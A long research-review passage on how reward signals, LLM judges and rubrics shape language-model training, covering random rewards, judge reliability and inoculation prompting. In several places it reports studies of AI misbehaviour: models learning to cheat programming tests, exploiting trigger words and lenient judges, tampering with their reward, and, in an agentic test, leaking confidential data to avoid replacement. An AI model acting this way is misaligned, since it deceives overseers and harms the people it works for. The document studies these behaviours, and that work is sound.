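Some models can tolerate a lot of this noise. Gupta and Joshi report that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of the training questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.85%. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. At that rate J is 0.4, and the theory predicts only slower learning. Some models evidently learn more than others from the same amount of information about correctness.

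Errors that the model can learn to trigger are much more harmful. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker for arithmetic problems also accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model trained with this checker solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on the extra reward from the trigger multiplied by how often the model used it before training. The reward tracked both correctness and the trigger, and the model's behaviour before training helped determine which one it learned.

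At J = 0 the reward tracks nothing, but training on it may still improve scores. Shao and co-workers reported in 2025 that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, according to the figures in Gupta and Joshi. Other model families didn't show such gains from random rewards.

These experiments mostly use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each question and the algorithm compares their rewards. An answer with reward rᵢ receives a weight, called its advantage, of

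$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

When a coin toss decides the reward and four answers out of eight win, those four get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1, whether or not they are correct. Over many tosses, the updates towards and away from any answer cancel out, so if the policy improves, something other than the reward's content must explain it.

**Clipping.** Shao and co-workers pointed to clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on how far one update can usefully change a word's probability. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 80% can rise to 96%, while a word at 5% can rise only to 6%. Clipping might therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. If its usual methods are good, that could raise its score even when the rewards are random.

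Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated how large this effect could be and concluded that it provides no meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's output less varied, but this doesn't guarantee better answers, because a model can become more certain of a mistake.

One proposal is that the model's strength matters, because a strong model gives fewer wrong answers that a coin flip could reward. In a group of eight answers, a model that is right 90% of the time has on average 0.4 wrong answers rewarded by chance, while one that is right 30% of the time has 2.8. This more easily explains why a strong model doesn't get worse under random rewards than why it improves.

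**Contamination.** *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that the Qwen models may have seen the test problems in pretraining, so that further training on anything similar helps them recall the answers. In its replication, random rewards and even rewards for certain incorrect answers improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but did little for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. The paper also suggests that tests underestimate the original Qwen model because the question format is unfamiliar to it, so part of the gain may come from learning the format. Chen and colleagues, however, report gains for some Llama models. Their experiments included distilled models, which are trained on another model's answers, so the two results needn't conflict.

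*Probe with Participation Trophies*, from September 2026, tested these explanations on two versions of OLMo-2, saved just before and just after it began pretraining on higher-quality, more task-focused text. The researchers had each version write answers to synthetic arithmetic problems and gave the answers random rewards. They then trained both versions on both sets of answers, with 16 runs for each combination. The table gives the average gain in percentage points.

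| Who wrote the answers | Gain of the earlier version | Gain of the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Later version | +2.9 | +13.7 |

Comparing results down a column shows the effect of better answers, which fits the proposal about model strength. Across a row, the answers and rewards are identical, but the later version still gains more, so what it learned in pretraining must affect how it responds to the same updates. Memorized answers can't explain all of the improvement, because the problems were newly generated.

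Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn, so a few words of instruction determined whether training could bring out skills the model already had.

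The best runs in these experiments look more impressive than they should. Random rewards provably carry no information about which answers are correct, but picking the best of 32 runs by test score reintroduces that information. The average gains in the table don't have this problem, and they are smaller.

The learner's prior knowledge is therefore the best-supported explanation for these experiments, though the role of clipping is still disputed. The results with random rewards weaken a common kind of evidence for the second view, but they don't refute it, because it makes no prediction about a reward that tracks nothing. If a model improves at something after training on a reward for it, the reward's content may have had little to do with the improvement, and finding out requires a run with random rewards. The results with moral rewards are less open to this doubt, because training the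 same model on different rewards produced opposite behaviour.

### Correct labels that still teach hacking

In the random-reward experiments, the rewards carried no information about the answers. Azarbal and co-workers found in 2025 that a model could learn the wrong behavior even when every label was right. They had it solve programming problems under a prompt that encouraged it to cheat the tests, discarded every solution that cheated, and trained it on the rest with the prompt removed, which is like giving the accepted solutions a reward of 1 and the others 0. After this training, the model cheated more often than before.

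The solutions the researchers kept were honest, but the reasoning before them contained more thoughts about cheating than usual. A policy-gradient update makes everything in a rewarded response more probable, including thoughts the model didn't act on in its final answer. The labels covered only the solutions, but training also reinforced the reasoning. The reward therefore tracked honesty, and the cheating came from how the researchers obtained the responses and how the algorithm spreads credit over them. A judge that also read the reasoning could have rejected these responses, but then the reward would have tracked a different property.

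### Whether the policy pursues the reward itself

A high reward signal is a property of every rewarded action. A policy might take up that property, pursuing the signal itself and cooperating only as a means of getting it.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would have no evidence against the view that its task is to maximize the reward signal itself. In their example, a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits equally well with the hypothesis that reward depends on the number on the box and the hypothesis that it depends on the number the camera sees. An agent that takes both seriously has a reason to test them, for example by holding a card with a higher number in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the agent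 learns that it can get reward without improving the world.

The same can happen with cooperation. As long as the log of its moves is accurate, an agent can't tell whether reward follows the moves or the log entries, but it could find out by defecting and changing the entry.

Training can't break this tie, unlike the one in CoinRun. Moving the coin lowered the reward for running right, but no situation can lower the reward for seeking reward, because a reward-seeking policy will do whatever is rewarded there. Designers can catch and penalize an attempt at tampering, but a reward-seeking policy that expects the penalty will behave well to get the reward. If training produces a policy that cares about cooperation, the cause must be something about the learner or the algorithm.

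The argument assumes an agent that thinks about where its reward comes from and plans to get more of it. Alex Turner denies that policy-gradient training will normally produce such an agent. He argues that a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these may have been about coins or cooperation rather than reward. On his blog, TurnTrout, he has since defended this view against people who think that reward hacking by language models refutes it. He replies that a model that writes the expected test results into its program has found an unintended way to complete the task, which is different from trying to raise the reward for its own sake.

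Turner identifies a reward optimizer by what it does when it can either complete a task without getting any reward or get the reward without completing the task. A system that reliably takes the reward is a reward optimizer in his sense, even if it contains no explicit representation of reward. The test again separates two things that went together in training, in this case completing the task and getting the reward.

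Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained its model Claude on a series of tasks that led gradually towards altering its own reward function. By his account, Claude did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. That fits his prediction but is limited evidence for it, because a reward-seeking model might also leave the function alone if it didn't notice the opportunity or had learned to avoid conspicuous misbehaviour. Turner says there are no experiments on kinds of reward-seeking that involve no tampering.

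Turner also does not think a model's written reasoning can settle the matter. When a model writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, it may only mean that it wants to do well. It may also be imitating what it has read about AI systems, or want reward as a means to something else. Such a sentence contradicts Turner's claim only if it means that the model values reward for its own sake.

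He has become less confident than he was in 2022, partly because language models already know about reward from pretraining. They may also have read that clever AIs always pursue reward, and may do so themselves because they think they are clever AIs. He also thinks it would be easy to make a model put reward first, perhaps just by telling it to. In each case, the learner's prior knowledge would explain the reward-seeking, since the same rewards wouldn't have the same effect on a network that had read nothing.

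Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. He has said he would be proved wrong if someone published a credible example of a trained system that chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time in a range of situations and also tries to influence the reward signal. The system's training must not have included instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of doing so. A second prediction concerns whether the behaviour would appear without the influence of stories about badly behaved AI, for example in a model that had read nothing about AI.

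Critics object that Turner's argument applies mainly to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO when they train a policy that doesn't plan. An agent that uses a model of the world to predict the reward from each option, and picks the option with the highest, pursues reward by design. Some also expect more capable agents to plan more, and so to pursue reward more consistently than people do. Turner's supporters can answer that people plan too, and many would still refuse a machine that promised them a lifetime of perfectly rewarding experiences. The disagreement is partly about which algorithm each side has in mind. If a policy learns to plan during training, rather than being built to rank options by predicted reward, what it plans for is as open a question as whether the CoinRun agent was pursuing the coin.

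## Whether language-model judges score what the rubric says

In most of these experiments, a program computed the reward exactly. A language-model judge scoring from a rubric may not apply the words as written, so the reward the policy receives may not reflect the property the rubric describes. The rubric's description can affect training through its meaning only if the judge's score depends on that meaning.

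Two tests can check whether a judge scores what the rubric says. The first changes the rubric and keeps the response fixed. Suppose a bakery and a florist share a van, the bakery's model proposes splitting the morning, and the criterion is "The reply meets the needs of both businesses". The judge should give the same verdict when the criterion is paraphrased and the opposite verdict when its meaning is reversed. The second test keeps the rubric fixed and changes only the property of the response that the rubric describes. If the reply now claims the van for the whole morning, but is just as long and courteous, it should lose the credit.

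Passing part of one test proves little. A judge that approved every polite reply would be perfectly consistent across paraphrases.

### Changing one property of a response

The second test needs pairs of responses that differ in one property only. Comparing the average scores of cooperative and uncooperative replies isn't enough, because the cooperative ones may also be longer or better written. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define a property's effect on a reward as

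$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

Here X is the prompt, Y(1) is a response with the property, and Y(0) is the same response without it. Normally only one of the two exists, so a language model has to write the other. But the model tends to change other things too. GPT-4o, for example, corrected typos without being asked.

Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting twice. They have the model remove the property and then put it back, and they compare the two rewrites with each other, ignoring the original. Let r be the original's reward, τ the effect of the property and e the effect of the unrequested tidying. The first rewrite earns r − τ + e and the second earns r + e, so

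$$\underbrace{r-(r-\tau+e)}_{\text{original minus first rewrite}}=\tau-e, \qquad \underbrace{(r+e)-(r-\tau+e)}_{\text{second rewrite minus first}}=\tau$$

To test the method, they used a property that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that start with one. One of these reviews scored −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant also removed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6, so comparing the original with the rewrite wrongly suggests that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero.

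The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and that these don't interact with the property. If the rewriter lengthens replies when making them cooperative and shortens them when making them uncooperative, the second rewrite won't cancel the change in length, and the estimated effect of cooperation will include the effect of length. Deciding whether a rewrite changed the right thing also takes judgement.

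RATE gave much smaller effects for length on several leading reward models than a comparison of average scores did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. These models don't read a rubric, but RATE needs only a function that scores text, so it would work equally well on a judge with a fixed rubric.

### Changing the rubric

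In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed a rubric's numbers without changing its meaning, so that 1 meant excellent instead of 5. A judge that follows the meaning should reach the same verdict with either version, and subtracting its reversed score from 6 should therefore give its original score.

Judges don't always give the same score when they see the same rubric twice, so Kim and colleagues first measured how often they do. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its score 97.7% of the time, but gave an equivalent score only 80.8% of the time when the scale was reversed. GPT-5.4 was less consistent to begin with, at 86.2%, but reversal lowered this only to 81.9%. Agreement fell by more than 2 percentage points in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. Larger models weren't always more consistent, since a Qwen3.5 model with 122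 billion parameters mostly did worse than one with 27 billion. The judges usually followed the reversed scale, but these results show that many are affected by the numbers themselves as well as by what the rubric says they mean.

In a harsher test, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reversed what criteria asked for in medical conversations from HealthBench, keeping the response the same. The judge changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. Random verdicts would have changed in half the cases, so the judge seems to have tended to give a response the same verdict whatever the criterion was. When the paper instead kept the criterion and compared a response written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the verdict reversed as it should in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

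These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The only judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model by 2026 standards, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria and the paired responses. A response can also fail both a criterion and its supposed opposite. For example, one that mentions no dose meets neither "gives the right dose" nor "gives a wrong dose".

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) found almost the reverse with checklists and stronger judges. Regrading the same reports with Claude Haiku and Claude Opus left 97.0% to 98.1% of 4,806 checks unchanged. Changing the rubric had a much larger effect. After four rounds of automatic revision, one measure of the rubric's performance fell from at least 97% to 5.6%, whichever of three Claude models applied it. But the three models come from one company and may grade in similar ways, so swapping them is a mild test of how much the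 judge matters.

The relative effects of the instructions and the choice of judge differ when a wider range of judges is tested. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models mark answers as right or wrong. More detailed instructions made judges less lenient by 28.9 percentage points, while switching to another judge changed leniency by up to 56.1 points. Accuracy rarely changed much.

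Language-model judges depart from rubrics in some recognizable ways. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a judge that credited an answer for being in English because the user had written in English, applying a general norm instead of the rubric's requirement. In another case, GPT-5.4 was checking whether a program combined its similar tests into one. It saw that some were combined and overlooked the rest. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion can change depending on which other criteria it evaluates at the same time, even when the response stays the same. Adding a criterion about thanking the florist could therefore change whether a reply gets credit for sharing the van.

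### Credit for missing content

A language-model judge can give a response a high score on a criterion even when the response lacks the required information or action. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) calls this vacuous credit. For example, a person with a stent asks how often they need check-ups and whether that depends on the region. The rubric gives credit for asking where the person lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives the credit anyway.

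To find out how strongly credit depends on the required content, they took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training. GPT-5.5 edited each response in two separate ways, once removing the content the criterion required and once removing some generic statements unrelated to the criterion. The table shows how often each version still earned credit.

| Judge | Required content removed | Generic statements removed |
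|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The second column accounts for the effect of any edit. Compared with it, removing the content the criterion required reduced GPT-4o-mini's credits by only 11 percentage points and GPT-5.4-mini's by 25. Both judges responded to that content, but most of the credit didn't depend on it. This may be partly because the sample contained only responses that had already earned credit, and some of them may have had little of that content before the edit.

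Because GRPO compares responses within a group, one undeserved credit can make training reinforce a response it should have made less probable. Suppose four responses receive rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.5, so training makes the first response more probable. If 0.3 of that response's reward was vacuous, its reward should have been 0.3 and the average 0.425, and training should have made it less probable.

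In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The response receives the lowest of the three as its credit for that criterion. They also revise loose wording during training, for example from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". Their full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over ordinary training with a fixed judge. The method also added a separate reward based on whether another model could answer questions from the response, so the total gain doesn't measure the effect of the wording alone.

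### When the text leaves the verdict open

If a rubric doesn't weight its criteria, a judge that reads each one correctly may still have to choose the weights to pick a winner. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about getting to a campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other picks a single option and stays within 12 words. The rubric lists all four as merits but doesn't weight them. If the first two count for 0.35 each and the others for 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. With the weights swapped, it loses by the same margin.

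Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models the exact result on each criterion, along with a rule that they must not pick a winner when the criteria conflict. All six followed the rule perfectly in cases without a conflict, but they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a model chose the same response regardless of presentation order, that response had won on more criteria, even though the instructions ruled out majority voting. In a similar test, models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. Reasoning helps a judge follow a rule for trade-offs, but only if the rubric contains one.

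The usual formula for rubric rewards avoids part of this problem because the designers set the weights. When a judge gives one overall score instead, its own criterion scores may explain surprisingly little of it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, asked judges to compare responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then to give an overall verdict. They tried to predict the verdict o from the five scores f with

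$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

and with a more flexible version that adds squares and products of the scores. The better of the two left 26.2% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained. For DeepSeek-R1-32B the figure was 70.8% with reasoning and up to 90.5% without. Some of that may be random variation, and some may come from criteria that aren't in the rubric.

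A good fit wouldn't prove that the criteria determined the verdict, either. The judges gave all six scores at once, so an overall impression could have shaped them all. This is plausible because the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. It matters even when the designers choose the weights. If a judge's scores for "takes account of the florist's needs" and "thanks the florist" always rise and fall together, moving weight from one to the other will hardly change which replies score best.

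The problem is larger in long specifications, where a developer lists many principles for a model to follow. For *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated over 300,000 requests that set one value against another. One request was about whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities. Claude Opus 4 argued for lower prices on grounds of fairness, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. On more than 70,000 of the requests, some of the twelve models favoured a value that others opposed.

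Zhang and colleagues then had three models judge whether responses complied with OpenAI's published specification. The judges' agreement was moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro approved a response that pushed back on the user's request, citing the specification's principle that the assistant should act like a conscientious employee. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it because the user had only asked for changes to text they had supplied, which the specification allows. If these verdicts were used as rewards, the choice of judge would determine whether training encouraged or discouraged pushing back.

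The researchers looked for difficult cases, so judges probably agree more about everyday requests. Their sample also leans towards values that Claude models express, because they drew those values from conversations with Claude. But training most needs guidance from a written principle in hard cases, and *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that forcing a verdict on them makes the judge's own values appear to have the rubric's authority.

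### Training against a judge

A policy in training adapts to its judge, unlike the responses discussed so far, and can benefit from both the judge's mistakes and the rubric's omissions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models then applied the same rubrics to the same responses, so any difference in score had to come from the judges.

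Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit and calculated the share of that credit, by rubric weight, that all three panel members rejected. In medicine, the share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it rose from 63% to 75% with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and ranged from 19% to 28% with the stronger one. These are conservative estimates of how much credit was wrong, because the panel had to reject it unanimously.

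The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave credit when a response met only part of a requirement, only implied what was required, or was on the right topic but missed the specific point. For example, a reply that mentions the florist's wedding but doesn't leave time for it could earn credit for being on topic.

In the second comparison, after medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something, and less than 9% went to being correct or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues think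 this encouraged longer answers with more claims, some of them false, though they present the link as a correlation.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal. The researchers also edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. They computed the reward first with the usual weighted sum, then with related criteria grouped so that each group earned credit only if all its criteria were met.

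| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase it | about +1 | about +1 |
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Remove the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 |

Paraphrasing had little effect, so the 7.3 points for naming an item aren't just noise. Under the weighted sum, an answer that dropped its most important advice but named one more item would score about 6 points higher, if the two effects add up. Training then moved the policy in that direction. Its score on the rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the same criteria, without rewording them, recovered about a third of that loss.

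The paper also shows that judges can disagree widely when they have no rubric. Two judges from different companies preferred the untrained model's medical answers, but in science one preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%. Without a rubric, each judge applies its own standards, so the panel's preference for the original model in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues is evidence that quality declined but does not measure the decline directly. The scores on physicians' criteria are better evidence, although a language model applied those criteria too.

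### Better judges and fuller rubrics

Weak judges and careless rubrics explain much of these problems. In the medical runs, using the stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95, and in science from 1.65 to 0.31. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge got worse after step 200, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving. But the panel, judging without the rubric, still saw overall quality decline with both judges, and even a perfect judge would reward only what an incomplete rubric lists.

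Stronger judges may bring diminishing returns. On medical criteria, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority 92.1% of the time, and GPT-5 agreed 92.6% of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from ambiguity in the criteria that no judge can remove.

One possible remedy is to improve the rubric. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, identified the clauses on which five judges disagreed most and had a language model clarify them. On news summaries, the judges then agreed with each other more, while clarifying other clauses chosen at random had little effect. But the judges' ratings came no closer to those of human experts. On two other datasets, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement with humans clearly improved. Clearer wording can therefore lead judges to agree on a reading that people did not intend. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026)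 had more success by fixing the interpretation of each criterion in advance, making the judge cite evidence from the text, and adjusting its scores to match how people use the scale. Scores became more stable when the wording changed and usually closer to human ones, but the adjustment relies on human scores as well as on the rubric.

Adding criteria helps with omissions the designers can foresee. It is easy to list the facts a good answer should contain, but much harder to list every way it could mislead. Likewise, a reply can meet every requirement in a rubric for cooperation and still be manipulative in a way nobody thought to exclude.

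The rubric's wording determines much of the reward when the criteria are specific and the judge is strong. It determines less with a weak judge, and least when the rubric uses a broad word like "cooperative" or leaves a conflict unresolved, because the score then depends more on the judge's habits. Supporters of the third view are right that editing a rubric can change the reward, but they can't tell from the edit alone by how much. Anyone who rewrites a criterion, retrains the policy and sees no difference should first check whether the judge's verdicts changed. If they didn't, the experiment tested how the judge reads the rubric and gives no evidence of how the policy would respond to a different reward.

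## Whether the learner's reading of a description changes what the same training teaches

When the learner itself reads a description, an experimenter can keep the training examples or the reward function fixed, vary only the description, and observe how the model behaves after it is removed.

Most experiments of this kind use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce supplied responses. The update is like REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for every supplied response, but there is no reward function, and the model doesn't generate the responses it is trained on. The text usually describes a value or a trait rather than a reward. These experiments can therefore show that words change what an update teaches, but they are only indirect evidence about descriptions of rewards.

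### Documents read before fine-tuning

Suppose an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. It may like affordable things, American things, or just cream cheese. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this ambiguity to test whether a model's earlier reading affects what it learns from such preferences.

Li and colleagues wrote two model specs, which are documents that set out how an assistant should behave. Both included the same cheese preferences, but one justified them by affordability and the other by a preference for American things. They then took two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, and trained each on synthetic documents discussing a different spec, a stage they call midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. Finally, they fine-tuned both copies on the same chat transcripts about cheese.

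The copy that had read about affordability later preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The transcripts covered none of these subjects.

The cheese transcripts strengthened one of the two values, and which one depended on the documents. To check whether the documents had taught the values by themselves, Li and colleagues also trained models on the documents and then on general instruction data without the cheese preferences. These models showed the values less strongly in new areas.

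A small example shows how identical data could have this result. Suppose a model chooses an item with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2ax+by)}}$$

where x is 1 if the item is affordable and y is 1 if it is American. The parameters a and b start at 0, and the 2 stands for documents that have made affordability more salient. Now train the model once to choose a cheese that is both affordable and American. With a learning rate of 1, a rises by 0.5 × 2 = 1 and b by 0.5. The model will then choose an affordable foreign item 88% of the time and an expensive American one 62% of the time. If the documents had put the 2 in front of b instead, the same cheese would have produced the reverse. Real models may not work this way, but the example shows that two learners can take different lessons from the same update.

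Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, agentic misalignment. In their test, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why arguments that the ends justify the means can fail. The fine-tuning used only short conversations, with no tools or long tasks.

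Midtraining on documents and fine-tuning together cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Li and colleagues report that neither stage alone reduced it nearly as much. When they left out the documents but included written reasoning in the fine-tuning examples, the rates were 48% and 14%. With up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples, however, Qwen3-32B's rate on this test fell to near zero without the documents. The documents seem to matter most when there are too few examples to make the intended lesson clear.

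The content of the spec mattered too. Li and colleagues compared a spec that stated five rules with two longer specs of equal length, one that added reasons for the rules and one that added detailed sub-rules. Some models trained on the bare rules reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding reasons reduced this from 20% to 2%, and adding sub-rules reduced it to 12%. The fine-tuning data for the three specs were equal in length but not necessarily identical, so the specs may not have been the only difference between the models.

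All this training was supervised, and the documents described an assistant's values, not a reward. But the same design would also work for a reward with an ambiguous purpose. An experimenter could have one model read that the matching reward is for cooperation and another that it is for acting in concert, then train both with partners who always cooperate and test them with partners who defect.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

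In inoculation prompting, the training examples show both a trait the trainer wants and one she doesn't. She asks for the unwanted trait in the training prompt, then removes the request after training.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When every training prompt began "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary questions in English, though still often in capitals. With an instruction to use capitals instead, it learned Spanish but not capitals. The training responses were the same in each case, so the instruction determined which habit the model learned.

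They also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, begins to behave badly in unrelated conversations. To find out whether the meaning of the prompt mattered, they compared four prompts on the same insecure code:

| Prompt | What it told the model | Did it reduce broad misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| General | It is a malicious, evil assistant | Yes |
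| Specific | Its code often has a subtle error, but it is otherwise helpful | Yes |
| Placebo | Users often ask it for code, and it is otherwise helpful | No |
| Trigger | Nothing, since the prompt was an arbitrary string | No |

The placebo is the most informative of these controls because it had nearly the same wording as the specific prompt but left out the fault. The specific prompt therefore can't have worked just because it was a system prompt about code.

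In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write in capitals when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. When the prompt during fine-tuning was "You are Bob", the model learned much less Spanish, about as little as when the prompt asked for Spanish outright. The same prompt did not have this effect on a model that had not learned to associate Bob with Spanish. "You are Alice" worked less well, and they couldn't explain why. The Bob result shows that a model's associations with a string can matter more than the string itself, although an association with Spanish is a very minimal kind of meaning.

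Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently reached similar conclusions in *Inoculation Prompting*. One of their four experiments resembles the problem of coextensive properties. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Every training review that mentioned ambience had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other one had a rating of 2 or lower. The test reviews reversed this relation, so a model that relied on ambience did badly. Telling the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambience recovered most of the lost accuracy. Naming another concept instead, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well.

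Wichers and colleagues propose that the more strongly a prompt brings out an unwanted trait before training, the more it reduces the model's learning of that trait during training. Across the prompts they tried, the correlation between the two was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other cases. This makes sense, because a model that already shows the trait when asked has little left to learn from examples of it. But the explanation can't be complete, since some of their prompts reduced how much the Qwen2 base model learned to cheat on programming tests, even though none had made it cheat before training.

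Small changes in wording could also matter a great deal. In a maths task that taught a model to agree with its users, the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the unwanted agreement, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. The two sentences mean almost the same thing, so the difference is hard to explain by meaning alone.

### What any fixed text can do

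A model may also learn to show a trait only when the text that accompanied its training is present. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* and argue that it explains part of the success of inoculation prompts. Any fixed text can have this effect, so removing an irrelevant sentence after training could make a trait seem to disappear.

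Irrelevant prompts, such as the fact that Venus spins clockwise, were tested in seven set-ups based on the experiments by Tan and Wichers and their colleagues. The prompts suppressed some traits strongly in one set-up and moderately in four others, including insecure code. The programming-test set-up was inconclusive. With Spanish and capitals, the prompts instead made the traits carry over better to new questions.

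A real inoculation prompt often suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Riché and Warncke then replaced the single fixed prompt with many paraphrases, thousands of them in the larger datasets. In most set-ups this restored at least some of the wanted trait but often brought back the unwanted one too. For insecure code, paraphrasing eliminated the reduction in broad misalignment.

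The effect of paraphrasing is harder to interpret than it looks, even though the paraphrases had the same content as the original request and these results therefore seem to be strong evidence against a role for meaning. The earlier two-parameter policy, in which z always counts and u counts only when a particular text is present, shows why.

Suppose the model has one such pair of parameters for Spanish and another for capitals. Both z values start at −3, so the model shows each trait 5% of the time. An irrelevant text has u = 0 for both traits. A request for Spanish has u = 0 for capitals and u = 5 for Spanish, which raises the rate of Spanish to 88%. Training continues until the model shows both traits 99% of the time on its training prompts, and then the text is removed.

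| Text during training | Spanish afterwards | Capitals afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| One irrelevant sentence | 69% | 69% |
| One request for Spanish | 15% | 69% |
| A new paraphrase of the request each time | 40% | 99% |

With a fixed text, the learning is split equally between z and u, so removing the text removes half of what the model learned. This conditionalization affects both traits. The request for Spanish also leaves the model less Spanish to learn, which affects only that trait. When the paraphrase changes every time, no single u is trained enough to change much, so nearly all the learning goes into z. Spanish then returns partly and capitals return completely, even though every paraphrase still has its full effect through meaning.

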